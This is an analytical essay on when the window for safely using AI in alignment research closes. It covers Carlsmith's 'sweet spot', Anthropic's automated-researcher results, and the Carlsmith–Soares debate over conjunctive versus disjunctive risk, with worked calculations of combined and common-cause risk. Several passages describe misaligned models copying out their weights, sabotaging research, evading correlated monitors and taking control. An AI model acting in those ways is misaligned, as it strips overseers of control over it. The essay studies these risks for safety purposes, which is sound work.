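# What ends the safe period for AI-assisted alignment research: one risk or several combined

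## The period when AI can help alignment research without yet being catastrophically dangerous

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. It includes practical work, such as training a chatbot to stop agreeing with whatever its user believes or testing whether it lies under pressure, and work closer to philosophy, such as deciding what evidence would justify trusting a system smarter than the people checking it. The field is young and has few experts. Some of them expect companies to build AI systems that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task ("superintelligence"), perhaps soon, and doubt that human researchers will have solved alignment by then.

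Some researchers want AI systems to do much of the work of alignment research. The plan requires systems that can speed up the research substantially but can't yet cause a catastrophe, such as taking control away from humans or helping someone kill on a huge scale. The window is the range of AI capability that meets both conditions, given the safeguards in place. It might close when the first single danger grows too large, or earlier, if several moderate dangers add up or trigger one another.

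### Why give the research to AI systems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for the plan in *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, a series of essays from 2025. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which help to build still more capable ones. In the safety loop, AI systems help with the work that keeps such systems safe. If companies automate the capability work but leave the safety work to people, those people will probably run out of time unless somebody holds AI development back long enough for them to catch up. Carlsmith favours restraint but worries that large amounts of it, such as a sustained global pause, will be hard to get. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a similar shortage of human researchers from inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They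 say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

Carlsmith focuses on building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely performs every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A safe superintelligence would meet that definition, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence. Weaker systems would plausibly meet it too, and Carlsmith thinks the MVP is much easier to build, though he admits that this is open to dispute. Anyone who built one would then have a lot of fast expert help with the remaining work on safe superintelligence. Carlsmith also allows that even unlimited research at the level of top humans might not be enough, in which case the plan fails however long the window lasts.

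### The two edges of the window

Carlsmith calls this window the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems in it can already help enormously with safety work but could not yet seize control of the world, "given our countermeasures". He calls it an especially important place to slow down. Slowing down would lengthen the window, because it is a range of capability and its duration depends on how fast developers move through it.

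The start of this period is blurry because some research is much easier to check than other research, and work that nobody can check is hard to automate. Carlsmith separates work judged by a score ("number go up") from ordinary experimental science, and both from conceptual research, which can only be checked by thinking about whether an argument holds. He is fairly hopeful about experimental work. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, posted as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he pointed out that alignment researchers can repeat experiments very fast and can read and alter every part of what they study, an advantage neuroscientists lack. He worries more about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling such questions by argument. AI systems could therefore become very useful for raising scores well before anyone can rely on them to judge overall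 whether a new system is safe.

When this period ends depends on the safeguards as much as on the AI system. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. The goal is to keep the frontier inside the range. The range grows when researchers learn to shape a system's motives, when developers restrict what the system can do, and when the rest of the world becomes harder to attack.

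Suppose a model could copy itself out of a company's servers if nobody were watching. It may be well within the safe period at a company with tight access controls and constant monitoring, but it is outside that period on the servers of a careless competitor or a thief. A company can also leave the safe period without training a new model, if its security gets worse or an attacker finds a vulnerability.

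Carlsmith argues that even systems that actively work against their developers could be in the sweet spot, if the developers can check the research for sabotage, get the systems to do their best work, and block every route to catastrophic harm, including any that the research itself opens. He adds that the idea should scare people and that it could only be a temporary measure. Beyond the sweet spot's upper edge, those routes are open, and safety depends on the system choosing not to take them.

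AI may not become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Carlsmith expects that an AI system able to take control from humans would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, so someone will probably have such research systems for at least some period before a loss of control. That seems right, but it leaves open how long the period would last. A system able to study the motives of AI systems will presumably also understand its own motives and know what stands in its way. If the abilities to do alignment research and to take control arrive almost together, a company in a race could pass through the period without noticing. Carlsmith's reasoning also covers only loss of control. A model might become useful to a terrorist before it becomes useful to an alignment researcher, in which case there would be no period safe from that danger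 unless other safeguards kept the terrorist away.

### What AI systems can already do for alignment research

The best recent evidence about when AI becomes able to help alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its rules). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

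An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if there was even one test it failed to improve on. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

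According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents did not know about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the AI agents found a method that did better than the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt and could not learn from results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 methods and is inflated because some of that many will score well by luck. For these reasons, the researchers write, "we do not treat this as a direct comparison".

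The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The results mostly support the value of trying many things quickly and cheaply (an agent cost about $4 an hour, a human researcher $150), which is a substantial benefit when human time is scarce.

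In a smaller follow-up, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what the plan would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The measurements covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on, so the two versions may well differ in other respects.

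All of this work can be judged entirely, or almost entirely, by a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Even without sabotage, such errors could leave developers confident that their next system is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to this fuzzier research. Unnoticed errors also make it hard to tell when AI has become capable enough to help, because a system that produces convincing but wrong research looks much like one that produces sound research.

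### Misuse, misalignment and structural disruption

Carlsmith's upper edge for this period concerns one catastrophe, the loss of human control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of dangers from advanced AI. It divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on what causes the harm and therefore which kinds of defence might work.

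Misuse means people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that pass human checking. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm.

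Structural risks, in their scheme, come from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. Structural disruption is somewhat narrower, covering harm that arises from how states, firms and institutions react to AI, through races, crises and overload. Suppose two rival governments each hear that the other is close to a military AI breakthrough, and both deploy barely tested systems for fear of falling behind. Their haste creates the danger, even though neither government set out to cause a disaster and the systems may be doing exactly what their operators want.

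Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds a copy run and alter the model. In such cases they would mainly apply the defences for each area involved, and they leave defences against combinations to future work. This is a sensible way to divide up engineering tasks, but less obviously a sensible way to decide when to stop, since a gap in one set of defences can also weaken another. They also exclude structural risks from their paper, arguing that a developer can do much less about them. That is probably true, but a company could then look safe on misuse and misalignment while its assessment leaves out the danger from everyone's reactions.

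### What it means for the window to end

People can mean different things when they say that the safe period is over. One possible meaning is that a catastrophe has happened. This is the clearest meaning but the least useful, because by then there is nothing left to decide.

They may instead mean that the risk is now too high to justify continuing, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Somebody has to estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and the answer will depend partly on what would happen if a developer stopped, such as whether less careful competitors would continue. Most arguments about limits on AI development use this sense, and the choice of rule below affects it most directly.

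They may also mean that researchers have lost access to the models. A company can withdraw a model, a government can forbid its use, or the computers that run it can fail. The research that relied on the model then stops, even if the model is no more dangerous than before. A developer can also switch off its most capable models because they look too dangerous, which leaves its alignment researchers with weaker ones.

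The simplest rule for deciding when the window ends is to set a separate limit for each danger, such as the risk of a major attack with a model's help. The window ends as soon as any one danger passes its limit.

Under a more permissive rule, the safe period ends only when several conditions hold at once, for example that a model could cause a catastrophe, that it would try to, and that the safeguards would fail.

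The remaining rule limits the total risk, which is the probability that at least one of several catastrophes happens, accounting for how they affect one another. Under this rule, the safe period can end while each individual risk is still below its own limit.

On a chart with misuse risk on one axis and misalignment risk on the other, separate limits form a rectangle, and a developer in the far corner, just short of both limits, still counts as safe. A limit on the total risk excludes that corner. If the window closes only when both limits are exceeded, a developer can be far past one and still be inside the window as long as it stays below the other.

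## Carlsmith and Soares on whether one failure is enough or several must coincide

A limit on total risk makes sense if the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would end the safe period. The more permissive rule makes sense if the risk is conjunctive, meaning that several failures have to coincide. The best-known dispute over which form fits AI risk is between Carlsmith and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose leading members expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods.

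### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation). He considered APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

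Carlsmith split the story into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table compares his numbers with those of two people who thought them too low, Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland |
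|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% |
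| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% | about 30% |

Multiplying is sound because the probability that A, B and C are all true equals the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given A and B. People can still put bad numbers into the formula, or multiply the probabilities of things that don't all have to happen.

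Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. He thought it would be very hard to build a useful system that never sought power under any circumstances, because training selects for behaviour that developers can measure and doesn't directly set a system's aims. But he also thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would probably catch many bad systems before release. On the fifth premise, he argued that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from humanity losing control of its future, and that people might respond before things got that bad.

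By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

The original 5% is a lower bound even for the danger it describes, because it omits cases such as someone building an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which the wrong people gain power through AI, and those caused by misaligned systems that don't seek power. So anyone using his figure to decide whether AI development is still safe would have to add the risks of misuse and structural disruption.

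### Soares's reply

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible, dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and the dangerous ones take over. Carlsmith again got about 5%, while Soares got 77%. Soares's quick numbers for the six-premise version came to only 69%, which he took as a sign that longer lists of premises lower estimates, including his own.

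Soares complained that people who want to sound reasonable give each premise a probability somewhere near 50%. Three such probabilities multiply to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this habit.

Carlsmith had also reversed the argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. Soares didn't accept this as a check. If catastrophe requires all six premises, one false premise is enough for survival. The reversed argument is therefore disjunctive, and the same habit of putting each premise near 50% pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

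Soares wanted to see an argument in which survival requires many things to go right. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community is competent and takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his real numbers, but the example shows what he means by disjunctive ruin, where any one failure is enough for disaster.

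Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether all three conditions are necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve alignment if the problem is easy. He thinks some arguments do require several claims to all be true, and a good formulation shows how many. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least about three separate claims: AI arrives, alignment is a real difficulty, and people fail at it. Soares agreed that some arguments need several claims to be true and others need only one, but he still thought survival required all three conditions.

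I doubt that the form of the argument explains most of the gap between them.

The charge of stretching the argument is weakest against the three-premise version, yet on that version Carlsmith's estimate is 5% and Soares's is 77%. On each of the six premises in the longer version, Soares's probability is at most 2.4 times Carlsmith's, but the differences multiply to a factor of 13.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree partly because they have different expectations of powerful AI. Soares thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because capability might pass through that range in a weekend. If so, developers would get little or no warning before the safe period ended. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was considering changing his fifth premise.

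They also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Soares points to COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that the world still won't ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power.

### Errors in both directions

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the downward bias the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which multiplied together Trump's chances of passing each of six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver counted a convention fight as the sixth stage, although Trump could skip it by winning enough delegates in the fifth, as he did.

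People may also fail to revise their beliefs enough as they imagine each stage succeeding. *The multiple stage fallacy* contrasts imagining a run of Trump victories with actually seeing one. A candidate who has won for months is probably strong, so his later stages should look much easier than they did at the start. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. One reviewer multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misalignment. He defended the method by pointing out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that the reviewer had still committed the multiple-stage fallacy, partly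 by leaving out other routes to disaster. The reviewer did estimate the risk from misuse separately, at 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment.

Long lists of ways to fail can inflate an estimate just as easily. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each item on such a list and then adds the probabilities up. Suppose an AI project could end in disaster in ten ways, each with a real probability of 2%. If someone guesses 5% for each, every error is small, but the sum is 50% instead of 20%. Adding also double-counts any future in which two of the disasters happen. People seldom write the sum down. They more often say that the case for disaster is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

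Harms gives an example that works the same way, although he uses it to warn against careless guesses about individual stages. To survive a century of superintelligence, humanity has to survive every year of it. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds generous, but it leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century.

One way to catch either bias is to break the same outcome down differently and see whether its overall probability changes. Carlsmith did this in his appendix and got about the same answer each time, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises. Soares's answer changed by eight percentage points.

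### Both forms apply to the safe period

Any one of several events could end the safe period. Someone could steal the weights of a powerful model or cause a mass-casualty disaster with a model's help, or a misaligned model could escape its developer's control. But each of these events requires several things to happen together.

For a terrorist to start an epidemic with a model's help, the model must know enough to help, and the terrorist must get access to it and get round its refusals. He must also stay committed through months of work. Then the remaining defences must fail, from the firms that screen DNA orders to the public health agencies that contain outbreaks.

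To take control, a misaligned model must be capable of it, have aims that lead it to try, have permissions that give it the opportunity, and get past its monitors. Stealing the model requires a capable thief with a motive and a gap in the developer's security. The thief or a later owner would still have to do something terrible with the copy, but the developer's safeguards could no longer stop them.

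The condition for a catastrophe is (capability *and* access *and* harmful intent *and* failed defences) *or* (capability *and* misaligned aims *and* access *and* failed monitoring), with a further bracket for each further route. "Many things have to go wrong" and "any one of these would be enough" are both true, because everything in a bracket must hold but only one bracket has to be satisfied.

The permissive rule is reasonable inside a bracket, but it fails if a company applies it across brackets, for example by assuming that a well-aligned model protects people from a terrorist who uses it. People who favour disjunctive arguments can make the opposite mistake and count every weakness as a separate disaster. For example, a hostile user, a weak refusal system and a model that knows how to make a pathogen are all parts of one route to disaster.

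Some links belong to more than one route. The same security team may have to keep out the thief, notice the terrorist's stolen login and watch the misaligned model. If that team is weak, all three routes become easier.

There may also be many developers, and a small chance of failure at each can add up to a large chance that at least one fails. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that would. He suggests thinking like a board-game player who looks for a position from which winning is fairly secure.

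Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good outcome would involve many things outside his report, including the misuse of aligned systems. That is a fair defence of a report on one danger, but a developer deciding whether to continue has to consider all of them. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, compared with 30% for Carlsmith's six premises alone.

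### The many risks argument

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a disjunctive argument against governments racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their rivals. They define AGI as AI agents at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. Supporters of such a race often hope that faster AI progress will also help to solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's "many risks argument" is that solving alignment would address only one of several independent routes to catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

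They list five dangers. Misaligned AGI could take over. Someone could use aligned AGI to dominate the world. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapse. Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until humans no longer had real control. Each danger can also return. For example, safeguards that prevent misuse of one generation of models may not prevent misuse of the next.

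Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If they are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is higher than the chance of the most likely one, and a perfect solution to alignment would leave four of the five in place.

Independent risks would also make speed more dangerous. A race leaves less time for alignment research, and some of the other dangers call for laws and international agreements, which take time to negotiate no matter how capable the AI systems are.

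However, the claim of independence is too strong. In the paper's account, misuse and preventive war both depend on AGI bringing a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate every rival), or on governments believing that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question whether a small lead in AI would bring such an advantage. If it wouldn't, one group is less likely to dominate the world, and governments that understand this have less reason to attack. Likewise, the collapse of institutions and the gradual loss of control both become more likely if societies adapt too slowly.

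All five risks depend on AI becoming much more capable, which the paper assumes because supporters of a race assume it too. This assumption matters less for the safe period than for a forecast to 2070, because anyone asking whether a system at a given level of capability is safe has already assumed that someone will build it.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real risks to be combinations. Misuse can lead to misalignment if someone corrupts a model's training, and competition can make misalignment worse by rushing companies into deployment. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit any single category. This is good evidence that the categories overlap, but little evidence of how often one disaster would trigger another.

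The risks could also be negatively related. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say learning that misaligned AGI is unlikely to take over may raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. A plausible reason is that a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. If so, a developer that lowered its estimate of takeover risk would be too optimistic if it lowered its estimate of total risk by the same amount.

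In an extreme case, either models turn out obedient and someone uses them to cause a catastrophe, or they turn out disobedient and cause one themselves. A developer who thinks the two equally likely would put each danger at 50% and be certain of a catastrophe. If the dangers were independent, with the same odds, there would be a one in four chance of escaping both.

Similarly, a safeguard against one risk can make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most powerful models, which helps against some dangers but could concentrate power further.

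Separate thresholds can work for negatively related risks if the developer reassesses every danger whenever it learns something important about one. Good news about alignment would then raise the misuse estimate, perhaps past its limit. Separate thresholds work less well if different teams assess the dangers months apart, or if both estimates end up just below their limits.

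## A worked calculation of combined risk

Suppose an AI company assesses a new model and puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 0.4% from misuse, 0.5% from misalignment and 0.6% from structural disruption. Its policy is to stop if any one of these risks exceeds 1%, so it carries on. The numbers are only illustrative, as no real company can measure such risks to a tenth of a percentage point.

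The people outside the company may care more about the chance of any catastrophe at all. The easiest way to find it is to work out the chance of getting through the year without one. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe has no bearing on whether another happens, the chance of escaping all three is 0.996 × 0.995 × 0.994, or about 98.51%. That leaves a 1.49% chance of at least one. For any number of independent risks p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the formula is:

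P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The company passes three separate tests at 1% but would fail a single test that limited its total risk to 1%. Separate limits aren't necessarily a mistake, because the company could have set them lower. With three limits of a third of a percent each, the total could never go above 1%. But the company would have to stop over a misuse risk of 0.4% even if the other two risks were zero, whereas a 1% limit on the total would let it continue.

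The formula only works for independent risks, but two bounds hold however the risks are related. The combined risk is at least the largest single risk, here 0.6%, because every year with a structural catastrophe counts toward the total. It is at most the sum of the risks, here 1.5%, because the sum counts every year with a catastrophe at least once. A limit of 1% lies between these bounds, so the company can't tell from its three numbers alone whether it has passed the limit.

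If the risks are independent, the company's combined risk is 1.49%, just below the upper bound of 1.5%. The two figures are close because risks this small very rarely happen in the same year by chance. For two risks of 0.4% and 0.5%, the probability is one in 50,000. Assuming that small risks are independent therefore gives nearly the highest possible combined risk, provided that each of the separate numbers is right.

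### Correlation and triggering

People who say that AI risks are connected may mean that the risks tend to happen together, or that one makes another more likely than the assessors thought. These two kinds of connection have opposite effects on the total risk.

Correlation is easier to see with larger numbers. The table shows two risks of 10% each, related in three different ways.

| How the two risks are related | At least one happens | Both happen | Average number of events |
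|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% | 0.2 |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |

The average number of events is the same in every row, but correlation bunches them, so more years have none and more have two. Bunching lowers the chance that the safe period ends this year, because a single event is enough to end it. In the imaginary company's case, perfect bunching would reduce the total from 1.49% to 0.6%, which is within a 1% limit.

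Greater correlation between the risks is worse for whoever has to deal with the disasters, since two at once may need more people and equipment than anyone has. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, derive conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic. The same change would count as an improvement if we measured only the chance of at least one disaster.

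Triggering works differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious misuse incident this year, such as a large cyberattack carried out with the company's model. In a year without one, the chance of a crisis between two states is 2%. In a year with one, it is 12%, because the victim may blame a rival government. The overall chance of a crisis is then

(90% × 2%) + (10% × 12%) = 3%

and anyone who quotes 2% has left out a third of the danger.

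This could easily happen to the imaginary company. Its 0.6% risk from structural disruption might come from a 2% chance of a crisis multiplied by a 30% chance that a crisis becomes a catastrophe. Including the triggered crises raises that risk to 0.9%. All three risks are still below 1%, so none exceeds its separate limit, but the total has risen from about 1.5% to about 1.8%.

The correction is needed only if the 2% excludes triggered crises. If the team that produced it averaged over years with and without a misuse incident, 2% is already the overall chance, and the chance in a year without an incident must be lower, at about 0.9%. When the separate figures are correct averages, no connection between the risks can push the total above the sum of those figures. So when someone warns that interactions make the total much worse than the separate assessments suggest, it is useful to ask whether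 each team assumed that everything outside its own subject would go well.

Teams that divide the work by subject will probably sometimes make that assumption. An expert on pathogens has no special reason to think about how a government would react to an outbreak. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls such later consequences second-order risks, giving the example of mass unemployment from automation leading to political breakdown, and notes that the literature often neglects them. Chin distinguishes these from "non-linear" risks, in which small failures interact within one complex system, as when a minor disruption to a supply chain sets off feedback loops that bring it down. A team could miss either kind by following a single path from a model's abilities to the harm.

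### Safeguards that fail together

Correlation between separate routes to disaster lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but correlation between safeguard failures along a single route makes that route more dangerous, because a catastrophe there requires all the safeguards to fail.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A reactor may have two pumps when it needs only one, but the same flood or maintenance error may stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and most safety assessments of nuclear plants have found it to be the main reason backup systems are unavailable.

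The simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into a fraction β (beta) that hits all the components at once and a remainder that strikes each one independently. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the AI company relies on two safeguards against a misaligned model: a monitor that reads what the model does, and access controls that limit what it can reach. Each fails on 1% of the occasions when the company needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of occasions. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes that make both fail, both fail on 0.1% of occasions from those causes and on another 0.0081% by coincidence. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

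The company's 0.5% for misalignment might rest on this calculation. If the company expects the model to make 50 dangerous attempts in a year, and an attempt gets through only when both safeguards fail, then independent failures give a yearly risk of 0.5%. If a tenth of failures are shared, the risk is about 5.3%, more than five times the company's limit. This calculation assumes the 50 attempts are independent of each other. If the shared weakness is permanent, such as a flaw in the software that both safeguards run on, the failures will be concentrated in the companies that have the flaw, and the yearly risk for a typical company will be lower.

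A third safeguard would help little. If the same shared causes disable it too, the chance that all three fail on a given occasion is still 0.1%, however rarely they fail for other reasons. Halving the fraction of failures that come from shared causes, to a twentieth, would help more, bringing the chance that both of the original safeguards fail down to about 0.06%. Having different people build the two safeguards, or running them on different computers, might achieve this.

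The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. American nuclear regulators now mostly use more detailed versions that allow some components to survive, and they estimate the shared fractions from long records of equipment failures. AI companies have no comparable records, so the tenth in this example could just as well be a hundredth or a half. For two monitors built on the same language model, it might be higher still, since a trick that fools one will often fool the other.

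A weak security team makes disasters more likely to happen in the same year. This overlap would slightly lower the combined risk if the separate risks stayed the same. But a weak team also raises the separate risks, and at these levels that increase affects the combined risk far more than the overlap does.

### How the risks grow with time and capability

The company's 1.49% is a risk for one year. If nothing changes and it keeps the model running for five, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9851⁵, or about 7.2%. A risk limit is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies a period. Slowing down inside the window, as Carlsmith recommends, also adds risk, because a longer stay at the same level of capability means more years of exposure. It is worthwhile only if the research done in that time reduces later risks by more than the extra exposure adds.

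Statisticians use hazard rates for risks that change over time. A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If several kinds of catastrophe are possible and no two can happen at the same instant, the hazard rate for the first catastrophe of any kind is the sum of the separate hazard rates.

Suppose that misuse, misalignment and structural disruption each have a hazard of 0.1% a year, that each hazard doubles with every step up in AI capability, and that the company's limit is 1% a year. A single hazard has to grow tenfold to reach the limit, which takes about 3.3 doublings. The total starts at 0.3% and reaches the limit after about 1.7 doublings. A company that limits the total will stop about 1.6 doublings sooner than one that waits for a single hazard to reach the limit. This gap doesn't depend on the starting value or the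 limit, because the total of three equal hazards is always three times any one of them, and growing by a factor of three takes log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings. If each step takes six months, limiting the total ends the safe period between nine and ten months earlier.

With unequal risks, the gap is the number of doublings between the largest risk and the sum. For the original 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, it is about 1.3. The total passed 1% a little over half a doubling ago, and the structural risk will pass it in about three-quarters of a doubling. Combining risks matters most when several are of similar size. If the three risks were 0.9%, 0.05% and 0.05% instead, the gap would be only about 0.15 doublings, and the choice of rule would matter little.

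The gap also matters less the faster the hazards rise. If capability leaps ahead in a weekend, as Soares thinks it might, 1.6 doublings could take only hours, and neither rule would give a company time to react. The choice between the rules matters mainly to people who expect the hazards to grow gradually enough to be measured as they rise.

### What first disasters can't reveal

It is hard to learn from experience how the risks depend on one another, because the first disaster often makes it impossible to find out when the others would have happened. Statisticians call causes related in this way competing risks. Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, gives the example of women who start using an intrauterine device. They may stop because of an accidental pregnancy, because the body expels the device, or because a doctor removes it for medical or personal reasons. If a woman has hers removed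 in March, nobody can know whether her body would have expelled it in June.

Similarly, if a government permanently shuts down a company's AI models after a cyberattack, nobody learns whether one of them would have escaped the following year.

No collection of such histories, however large, can settle the matter, as Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*. He considered laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, an animal has a potential survival time, the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the cause of death.

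Tsiatis assumed that the experimenter knows exactly what proportion of animals die of each cause at each age. From this, we can calculate the rate at which each cause kills the animals still alive at a given age. If we treat each rate as the hazard of an independent cause, we get an imaginary population with exactly the same deaths at the same ages from the same causes. This is always possible, so independent causes could have produced any results that related causes produce. Researchers who assumed independence sometimes found that their model fitted the data, but Tsiatis pointed out that this was no evidence that the causes were independent.

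In his own example, there are two causes of death, and animals that would survive one for a long time tend to die early from the other. In one version, his formulas imply that 37% of animals would reach age 10 if the first cause were the only danger. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the two causes were independent, but made no other mistakes, would estimate 14%.

This sort of error matters to anyone deciding which risk to work on. How long the safe period would last if researchers solved misalignment depends on how the other risks would behave without it, and the record of first disasters doesn't contain that information.

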